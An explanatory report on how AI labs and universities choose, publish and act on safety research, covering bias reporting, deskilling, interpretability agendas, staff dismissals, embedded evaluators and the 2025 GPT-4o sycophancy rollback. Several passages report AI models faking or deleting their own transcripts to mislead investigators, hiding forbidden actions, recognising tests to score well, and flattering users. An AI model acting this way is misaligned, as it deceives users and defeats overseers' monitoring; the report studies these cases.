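| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Environmental cost | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Reporting on bias became about a third less detailed after 2023, while reporting on sensitive content changed less. Different developers released models each year, which could distort the average scores, but Reuel and colleagues found similar declines when they followed individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and Google's and Anthropic's reports followed a similar pattern. A grid that records only whether a document considers a harm can't show this loss of detail.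 The decline may have ended, since the average score for bias rose to 1.1 in the third quarter of 2025, though only 11 models came out in that quarter.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers, who gave several reasons for the pattern. One company interviewee said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that staff played it down because of the political climate. The same person said evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another interviewee said companies concentrate on toxic content because it can damage their reputation, and a third said it is easier to measure. Ten people are too few to rank these explanations, but they work or have worked close to the decisions.

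Outside researchers gave far more detail than developers, with an average score of 2.6 against 0.8. The comparison favours the outside researchers, because Reuel and colleagues found outside evaluations by searching for the study's seven subjects, but scored each developer's report on all seven whether or not it mentioned them. Outside researchers also can't supply some of the missing information, because only the developer knows how much electricity a training run used or what it paid the people who labelled the data.

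### Deskilling and dependence

Chalkidis and Søgaard focus mainly on two harms that they think AI safety has overlooked. One is deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a person who lets an assistant write every difficult letter may become worse at writing them. The other is addiction, in which someone repeatedly fails to control their use of a chatbot and continues despite serious harm. Psychiatry's main diagnostic manuals don't yet recognize addiction to generative AI.

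There is early evidence for both harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe research by Budzyń and colleagues on doctors who performed colonoscopies with an AI assistant and then became substantially worse at doing them without it. In a trial by Wiles and colleagues with almost 1,000 management consultants, those who had AI help did better on unfamiliar data science tasks but worse on technical questions about the skills involved. Fang and colleagues at MIT, working with OpenAI, followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent the most time with it were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more emotionally, though loneliness may have led them to use it more. Many of the other studies rely on surveys in which people describe their own habits, or cover an unusual group such as users of a single companionship app.

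AI conferences have published almost nothing on deskilling or addiction. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only 10 papers on cognitive and mental health of any kind among about 18,000 in 2025. From 2022 to 2025, they found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction. One of those two, from 2023, was about software that learns when to suggest a break.

These numbers are approximate. The researchers searched for deskilling with only a few terms, such as "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so they would have missed a paper about "loss of expertise". They also had too many papers to check the matches by hand. But the conclusion would hold even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers. The true number for 2025 would then be 100, or about half of one percent, while more than 2,000 papers that year concerned AI safety in some form.

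"Neglected" needs a qualification, because researchers are studying deskilling and dependence, but they mostly publish where the engineers who train the models are unlikely to read about it. Most of the research that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite to show these harms are real comes from universities, and some comes from companies. The colonoscopy study appeared in a medical journal, and others appeared in journals of psychology, marketing and education. People who study lost skills seldom submit to machine learning conferences.

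### Why universities neglect the same harms

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five connected causes for the present priorities, and acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Companies must obey the law, which covers discrimination and illegal content more fully than fading skills. They want products that people trust and are comfortable using, which favors work on false and offensive answers. Some harms are more tangible because a tester can see them in a single piece of text. Researchers under pressure to publish choose problems where they expect quick progress. Finally, industry has so much money, computing power and talent that academics tend to follow its agenda, which Chalkidis and Søgaard call "academic research capture".

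Companies seem to have the strongest commercial motive to leave out research on users' dependence on AI. A chatbot that tells a lonely user to log off and call a friend reduces its maker's traffic, and someone who can no longer write a report without an assistant is likely to remain a customer. This could explain why system cards contain so little about dependence. It can't explain why universities publish so little about it at AI conferences, unless industry influences them too.

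There is good evidence that universities depend on industry. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defense, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper also argues that universities can't get data and computing power on comparable terms, and that this has already affected what safety researchers study. Companies' papers are also influential, averaging 78 citations each in the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, against 22 for universities' papers. The companies' average is probably too low, because the database lacked the roughly 13,000 citations of one of OpenAI's most famous papers.

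Dependence on industry is a convincing explanation for the shortage of post-deployment research. A researcher studying how a chatbot affects its users ideally needs records of their conversations, which the company holds. Access seems to be getting worse. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, developers' average score on a 100-point transparency measure fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and use after deployment was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Companies' commercial decisions can therefore lead universities to neglect a subject even when the universities have no commercial motive.

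The same explanation works poorly for deskilling. Shen and Tamkin, whose work Chalkidis and Søgaard cite, studied it with 52 novice programmers, some of whom had an AI assistant. Plenty of university departments could afford that. Tamkin was also lead author on Anthropic's paper about Clio, its tool for studying how people use Claude, so someone from industry was studying a subject that industry is said to keep academics away from. The time it takes and the conventions of their field are more likely to discourage AI researchers from studying deskilling. Following people for a year produces one paper, while running a new benchmark on twenty models takes a few weeks.

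The newest count, in Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), supports this. It covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and a second model's labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all. Silva defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing very capable models, and puts discrimination and most privacy research under ethics.

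| Kind of evidence or method | Share of safety papers | Share of ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Study of a model's internal workings | 38% | 2% |
| Studies of people | 1% | 11% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 5% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 5% |

Even in ethics, a field that grew out of studies of deployed systems such as face recognition and hospital software, only one paper in twenty now uses evidence from a system in use. Silva doesn't separate companies from universities, so the table can't show which are responsible. But the pattern is widespread and companies publish relatively little in the field, so it probably depends a lot on what is quick and possible to measure.

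The critics have a stronger case on bias. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics papers, most often about fairness and discrimination, stayed between 5% and 7%, so their number almost quadrupled as the conferences grew. Strauss and colleagues found that this work came increasingly from universities. Researchers without a product therefore kept studying a harm that companies had largely stopped writing papers about. If bias had become less important or too hard to measure, university researchers should have lost interest too.

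Responsible AI's share of conference papers may well have fallen in 2024, even though the number of papers on it rose. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counted 29% more responsible AI papers at leading conferences in 2024 than in 2023, and took this as a sign of rising interest. But papers on all subjects increased by 35% that year at the ten conferences in Silva's study. The two lists of conferences differ, so the comparison is inexact.

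What a field calls safety also affects who hears about a problem. Several papers in Silva's collection found that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers or alignment training harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety tools, but the papers presented them as ethics research. Of 254 papers that focused on race, three described the harm in the language of safety. Silva argues that whether the field counts a harm as a catastrophe depends on who is harmed. Silva acknowledges that the study's definitions put most bias research outside safety from the start, but the count of papers using safety language doesn't depend on those definitions.

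In *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, the peer-reviewed version of their study, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) blame both "commercial imperatives" and concern about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They argue that people who worry about a future model escaping human control tend to see the model itself as the danger, and so study it in isolation.

Of the 2,182 conference papers on safety in Silva's figures, only 28 (1.3%) are mainly about controlling models that may resist, deceptive models, dangerous abilities or biological risk. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72%. Many people choose those subjects because they fear a catastrophe, so that fear could still influence the research agenda. Companies also publish many of their tests for dangerous abilities in system cards, which conference counts leave out. Still, most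 of the conference papers study what researchers can do to a model on a computer, and few directly study existential risk or the ordinary use of AI products.

### Work that never becomes a paper

All of these counts miss research that companies don't publish. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, reportedly in part because it was holding papers back from competitors. Output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so secrecy may not explain all of the decline. A harm can seem neglected because nobody at a company is studying it or because the people who study it can't publish. Google's responsibility unit, for example, studies the psychological effects of chatbots, a subject on which Chalkidis and Søgaard found hardly any papers.

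The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort. Forty engineers might spend a year making a photo search work for people with dark skin and publish nothing, while a doctoral student publishes three papers on bias. A company can also describe a problem in a paper without fixing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable models rarely come with results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that there is no standardized data for tracking progress on fairness and privacy. With such data, researchers could check whether products had become fairer instead of counting papers on fairness.

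None of the newer counts separates companies from universities after March 2025, and the 2026 version of the comparison uses the same papers as the original. It is therefore unclear whether companies published more on dependence after it became a public controversy, or whether their papers on bias recovered along with the scores in their model reports.

Companies sometimes don't use the safety research they have. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained. OpenAI later admitted that it had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It was researching emotional reliance, a closely related problem, but said that this work had not "become part of the deployment process". The AI Disclosures Project says competition for market share led OpenAI to release the update despite conflicting test results. It also reports the opposing view of the AI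 researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers the episode an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about useful answers than about keeping people hooked.

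## How safety research is chosen and released inside AI labs

A lab decides what safety research to do, what to publish, and whether a finding changes a launch. Different people often make these decisions, and a lab can be permissive about one and strict about another. OpenAI, for example, was already studying emotional reliance when it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, but the research did not affect the release. Staff complaints usually concern only one of these decisions, but news reports tend to treat every complaint as evidence that a company puts profit before safety.

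### Anthropic's interpretability team

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, which holds information in long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't read directly. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behavior. In December 2026 the team announced that it was now concentrating on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

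Lindsey's reasons are about science and risk. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while the need for partial answers has grown. Developers mostly monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. AI models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

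The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote, plus their message board. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts. METR found small successful fakes in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better fakes that it had missed. The word "interpretability" does not appear in its 91-page report. Reading activations would have given the investigators evidence that didn't depend on the agents' own account, but they would have needed access to the model. METR couldn't query the main one, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

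One of the team's more promising methods translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the researchers train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original, so the description has to carry much of the same information. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

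Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. These uses show that the team's research reaches the product, but not whether it has ever delayed a release.

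### Why the team changed course

Commercial need, urgency about risk and research results would each lead to roughly this agenda. Anthropic sells Claude, and Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had filed to list its shares by late October. A production monitor protects a product, and a company with investors to satisfy may prefer research that produces useful results within 18 months.

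A complete explanation of a model would also be commercially valuable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that companies don't use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because developers can't fully set limits on its behavior. If full understanding had looked achievable, even a lab that cared only about sales would have had a good reason to keep pursuing it. So commercial pressure explains the team's shorter deadline better than it explains the team's choice of subject.

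Urgency about safety explains the deadline as well as commercial pressure does. A researcher who expects dangerous models within two years has little use for a method that would take ten years to develop. An investor and a frightened researcher could therefore approve the same plan, and readers of the plan could not tell which of them had more influence.

The best comparison for the role of research results is Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on which the team can measure its progress.

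The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many simpler features. It tried for months to raise a score for how well the technique reconstructed a model, but Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he doubts he learned much from this. When the team tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, they were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behavior, but much simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind. The team now aims to check after two weeks whether an exploratory project has led to anything testable.

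Other researchers can repeat these comparisons, so Nanda's explanation is easier to check than a general statement about priorities. But it comes from a commercial lab, and two companies that compete for the same customers may face the same pressure. If university groups had dropped the older agenda at the same time and for the same reasons, commercial pressure would explain little of the change.

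Some of the work is hard to explain by commerce alone. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, Nanda recalls, the model scored a perfect 0%. A company that only wanted a good score would have stopped there, but researchers investigated and found that the model had become much better at recognizing tests. They computed the difference between its activations on a prompt describing a test and on one describing a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activations. After that, the model seemed to stop treating prompts as tests, and they could measure its behavior again.

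Budgets might not settle the question even if Anthropic published them, because its safety spending would include teams that also help make the products it sells. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that studies the risks of AI models and also develops the "ideal persona" for Claude. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, and uses what it learns to improve products. The Societal Impacts team has collected the views of nearly 81,000 Claude users, and Anthropic has released a dataset for outside researchers.

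Goals announced in advance are easier to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists former research goals and the dates the company completed or changed them. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for getting past its guardrails against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 and declared the goal complete in October. The company chooses its own goals and judges whether it has met them, but outsiders can at least see when it abandons one.

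### Publication and contracts at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. The company had become reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. It had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, reportedly because publishing it might look hostile.

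DeepMind replied that it was committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind doesn't block papers about security flaws, and that the changes would help researchers frustrated at spending time on papers with no chance of approval. If that is right, publication rules also affect what people study, since few researchers would start a year-long paper they expected the company to block.

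DeepMind's safety researchers kept publishing. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 14 outputs from the company, including a report that sparse autoencoders had done badly on practical tasks and a paper on testing models for stealth. These would teach a rival little about building a better chatbot, so DeepMind had less reason to hold them back. But a list of published work leaves out any papers the company blocked, and the papers most likely to be missing are those that found Gemini less safe than a rival's model.

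In November 2026 the Washington Post reported a dispute over what DeepMind's staff in London may say. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), employees object to contract clauses that place lifelong restrictions on criticizing the company. Google says that it doesn't enforce the clauses against former employees, and that new hires now get different contracts. The researchers want Google to change the older contracts too. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) describes the central question as whether researchers can explain potential harms without fearing consequences from the company.

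Nearly every technology company has a confidentiality clause, which at Google stops an engineer from revealing how Gemini works. A ban on criticism goes further and could stop the engineer from saying, based on public information, that Google released a model too early. British law prevents employers from enforcing such clauses against some whistleblowers, such as people who report a danger to health or safety, but it sets stricter conditions for protecting those who go to the press.

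Google's reply makes a lawsuit against a former employee less likely. But it protects former employees less than a new contract would, because the company could change its practice later and a cautious person might stay silent anyway. OpenAI faced a similar controversy in May 2024, after Vox revealed that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI then released former staff from those agreements.

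The dispute at DeepMind is about clauses on what employees may say in public. Nobody involved has shown that these clauses stopped a study or changed a launch. The transfer of DeepMind's responsibility unit to global affairs is a bigger threat to safety staff's influence on launches, because it moves some of them further from the Gemini teams.

### Economic research at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the economic harms of AI, such as lost jobs. Its sources said at least two members of the economic research team had left in recent months. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

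WIRED also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the departure in an internal message. He argued that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it had to build solutions as well as publish research on problems, because it was itself releasing AI. A spokesperson said OpenAI had widened its economic research since hiring its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

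Critics expect commercial safety work to neglect harms that customers profit from. Job losses are a good test of this, because an employer that buys an AI system may save money by hiring fewer people. The accounts in WIRED fit the critics' prediction, but they would also fit an ordinary disagreement over weak findings, since forecasts of job losses are uncertain and a manager might reasonably ask for better evidence.

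OpenAI's published research doesn't settle the matter either. In September 2025 the company released GDPval, a test that compares AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The results might alarm workers in those occupations, but OpenAI sells AI to their employers and also benefits from showing how close its models have come. A list of the projects the team started, with the reason each unpublished one stopped, would be far more informative.

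### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a program manager.

The three gave different accounts, reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it after she asked it to.

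Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to a joint letter from the three researchers OpenAI fired, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

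OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published details. The three deny telling The Information about concerns over monitoring the Astra model. The Information published an article on the subject on 1 September.

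Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be accurate. A company might want its staff to talk to METR and still object to a particular message or to how someone sent a file. It might also use a minor breach as an excuse to remove someone inconvenient. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need the messages, the written rules and some record of how OpenAI treated similar breaches in other departments. Wang's case makes any single explanation less likely, because the reason she was given has no obvious connection to METR.

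The dismissals mainly affect what information leaves the company. In their letter, the three warned that current employees had become "afraid to speak", and Wang said colleagues had learned that raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. Staff who are afraid may choose less controversial subjects, share less with evaluators and raise fewer objections before a launch. The letter is good evidence that its writers expected this, but not that it has happened.

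They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what outside auditors could see. So far the company has not ended that work, and in mid-November it announced that METR would be one of four groups assessing it from the inside.

### What a few witnesses can establish

Testimony is most useful for particular events and rules. Google has effectively confirmed that the disputed clauses exist by saying it has changed them for new hires. A former employee can also reliably report the reason a manager gave in a meeting, though a written record would be better. Executives' actual motives are much harder for lower-level employees to know, and Balesni presents his explanation as a belief.

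Three researchers lost their jobs at OpenAI and a few economists had doubts about publishing there, but these cases are too few to show how common such problems are. As in the interview studies, who speaks could skew the picture in either direction, so a lack of complaints from former DeepMind staff would prove little.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote one letter together, so theirs are not three independent accounts. The complaints about limits on publishing are more independent, because they came from people with different specialties at two companies over a little more than a year. Miles Brundage gave such limits as one reason for leaving OpenAI, and similar complaints followed from DeepMind researchers in early 2025 and OpenAI's economists later that year.

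No comparable group of witnesses has said that managers forbade a safety study. There is also little testimony about launches, at least from these labs, although ethics workers interviewed elsewhere often described managers who refused to delay a product. Research staff may not be present when executives choose a release date.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators could make up for some of these weaknesses, because they can inspect the lab's records directly and don't depend on the lab for a salary. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI described its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

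| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within a scope agreed with each group |
| Can the company remove material from a report? | Yes, through narrow redactions | Yes, if it is confidential |
| Other limits on publication | No veto over METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights to publish | The company can request delays |

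In its first results from Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers.

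Anthropic would have had both commercial and safety grounds to redact information that would help rivals catch up, because publishing it would also speed up a race that many safety researchers want to slow. Readers can't see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

Even so, METR could tell the public that something was missing, whereas the public may never learn about a paper that a lab blocks internally. METR also said that Anthropic's risk report from August had understated the acceleration, something few employees would be free to say in public. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones, so METR's influence on the decision is uncertain.

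The comparison with bank examiners makes outside review of the labs sound more independent than it is. Examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't dismiss them because it dislikes their findings. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited it. It also does a growing amount of business with both. For example, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) that it planned to have METR review the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. If METR hopes to be invited back, it has some reason to be tactful about what it finds.

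Goodfire's position is more awkward because its owners could gain a lot from staying on good terms with OpenAI, the company it is assessing. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks over several months about buying the startup or forming a partnership with it. Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Such talks don't prove that an assessment is biased, and a company may want to buy an interpretability startup because its methods are good.

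Evaluators have the most influence over what the public learns. They have less over what a lab studies, particularly when the lab has to agree to the scope of their work. For example, a group that OpenAI brings in to examine how well it monitors its agents is unlikely to find out whether ChatGPT makes lonely people lonelier. Evaluators can try to influence a launch by warning executives privately or publishing a critical report, but a delay or a long argument over redactions may hold up the report until the model is already on sale.

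## Lawsuits, incidents and laws that make companies measure a harm

In April 2025 OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) or for emotional reliance on a chatbot. By the end of October it was testing for both and had published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. The dates of most steps in between are public, so we can examine what pushed the company to take them.

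### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to produce more like those that score well. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main score that limited sycophancy.

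OpenAI's updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had run four kinds of checks before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users; also questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
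| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it seemed slightly "off" |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | | Did not exist |

A larger user trial probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge whether it was good. If flattery earns approval, it raises both the training score and the trial result.

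OpenAI relied on its quantitative results over its testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call". The company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. But nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, and the researchers studying emotional reliance had no part in launch checks. Ali and colleagues' term "decoupling" fits this case because OpenAI had a written rule but no routine way to check whether a model followed it.

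OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a weekend of ordinary use revealed a problem the tests had missed.

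OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block a launch over behavior problems, including hallucination and deception, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track general progress than to block launches.

Customers noticed this harm, and OpenAI reversed it within days. People like Sarah Bird, who expect staff close to a product to catch problems early, can point to the testers who sensed that something was wrong, but a favorable user trial outweighed their concerns. OpenAI learned of the problem because the flattery was obvious enough to irritate people. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be happy with it, so a company that waits for complaints could take much longer to notice that dependence.

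### Lawsuits over self-harm

By then, families were already suing Character.AI, another chatbot company, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court gave the parties in Garcia's case 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

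A settlement ends a case without a verdict on whether the product was at fault, and the company's internal tests and messages may never come out at a trial. Character.AI's most visible response to lawsuits was to bar people under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025. A company that responds this way may protect the users most at risk without anyone learning how common the harm was.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, brought the first prominent case against OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and drawn him deeper into despair, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100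 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

Both sides' accounts could be true. A chatbot could recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer another time. A test that checks one reply at a time would count the hundred good answers, but a test of a whole conversation might catch the dangerous one.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. That release was in May 2024, almost a year before the update that OpenAI withdrew. If the claim is true, OpenAI's staff identified the harm long before the company had a test for it. The claim remains unproven, whereas OpenAI has confirmed that testers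 had doubts about the update in April 2025.

In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33. Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees them, has not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says it is a service. If it is a product, the families suing OpenAI could win by proving that a defect in its design caused the harm, without proving that the company was careless.

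In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In new suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, victims and their families allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the attacker's account to the authorities, but officials responsible for public relations overruled it. OpenAI disputes this description of its decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

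State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to keep people engaged and dependent. They also cite its unfulfilled 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research, which had helped its reputation.

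### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

On 27 October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress in a given week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three figures:

- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent
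- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

Even at the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in the spring, 0.15% is 750,000 people. The groups overlap, so the three percentages can't be added together.

OpenAI warned that the estimates could change a lot as its methods improved, because such conversations are very rare. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages, so false alarms could easily outnumber real cases, as can also happen with guardrails. The figures are also based on what people typed, so they can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

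The company had also built new tests of how its models respond. More than 170 clinicians helped. Some wrote ideal answers and others rated the models' replies. The table shows scores from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* for the August version of ChatGPT's default model and the version that replaced it on 3 October. Each score is the percentage of test answers that did not break OpenAI's rules.

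| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergencies (new test) | 27 | 93 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 51 | 98 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87 | 93 |
| Non-violent hate | 80 | 85 |
| Threatening harassment | 65 | 71 |
| Extremism | 93 | 93 |

Scores on the two new tests rose by 65 and 47 points, while scores on the older tests in the table rose by at most six. The public had been using the August model for weeks before anyone could have known how it scored on the new tests.

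OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for the test, so a score of 27 does not mean that the August model failed most people in distress. OpenAI also wrote the tests while it was improving the model, and used the same definitions of a good answer for both, so some of the gain may come from fitting the model to the tests. The improvement was smaller in other measurements. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory answers about psychosis, mania and similar conditions fell by 65% in real conversations after the October update. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable answers about these conditions, but they agreed with one another on which answers were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

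OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered self-harm, and the company said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide for future models. The safety document for GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025, included scores for both additions.

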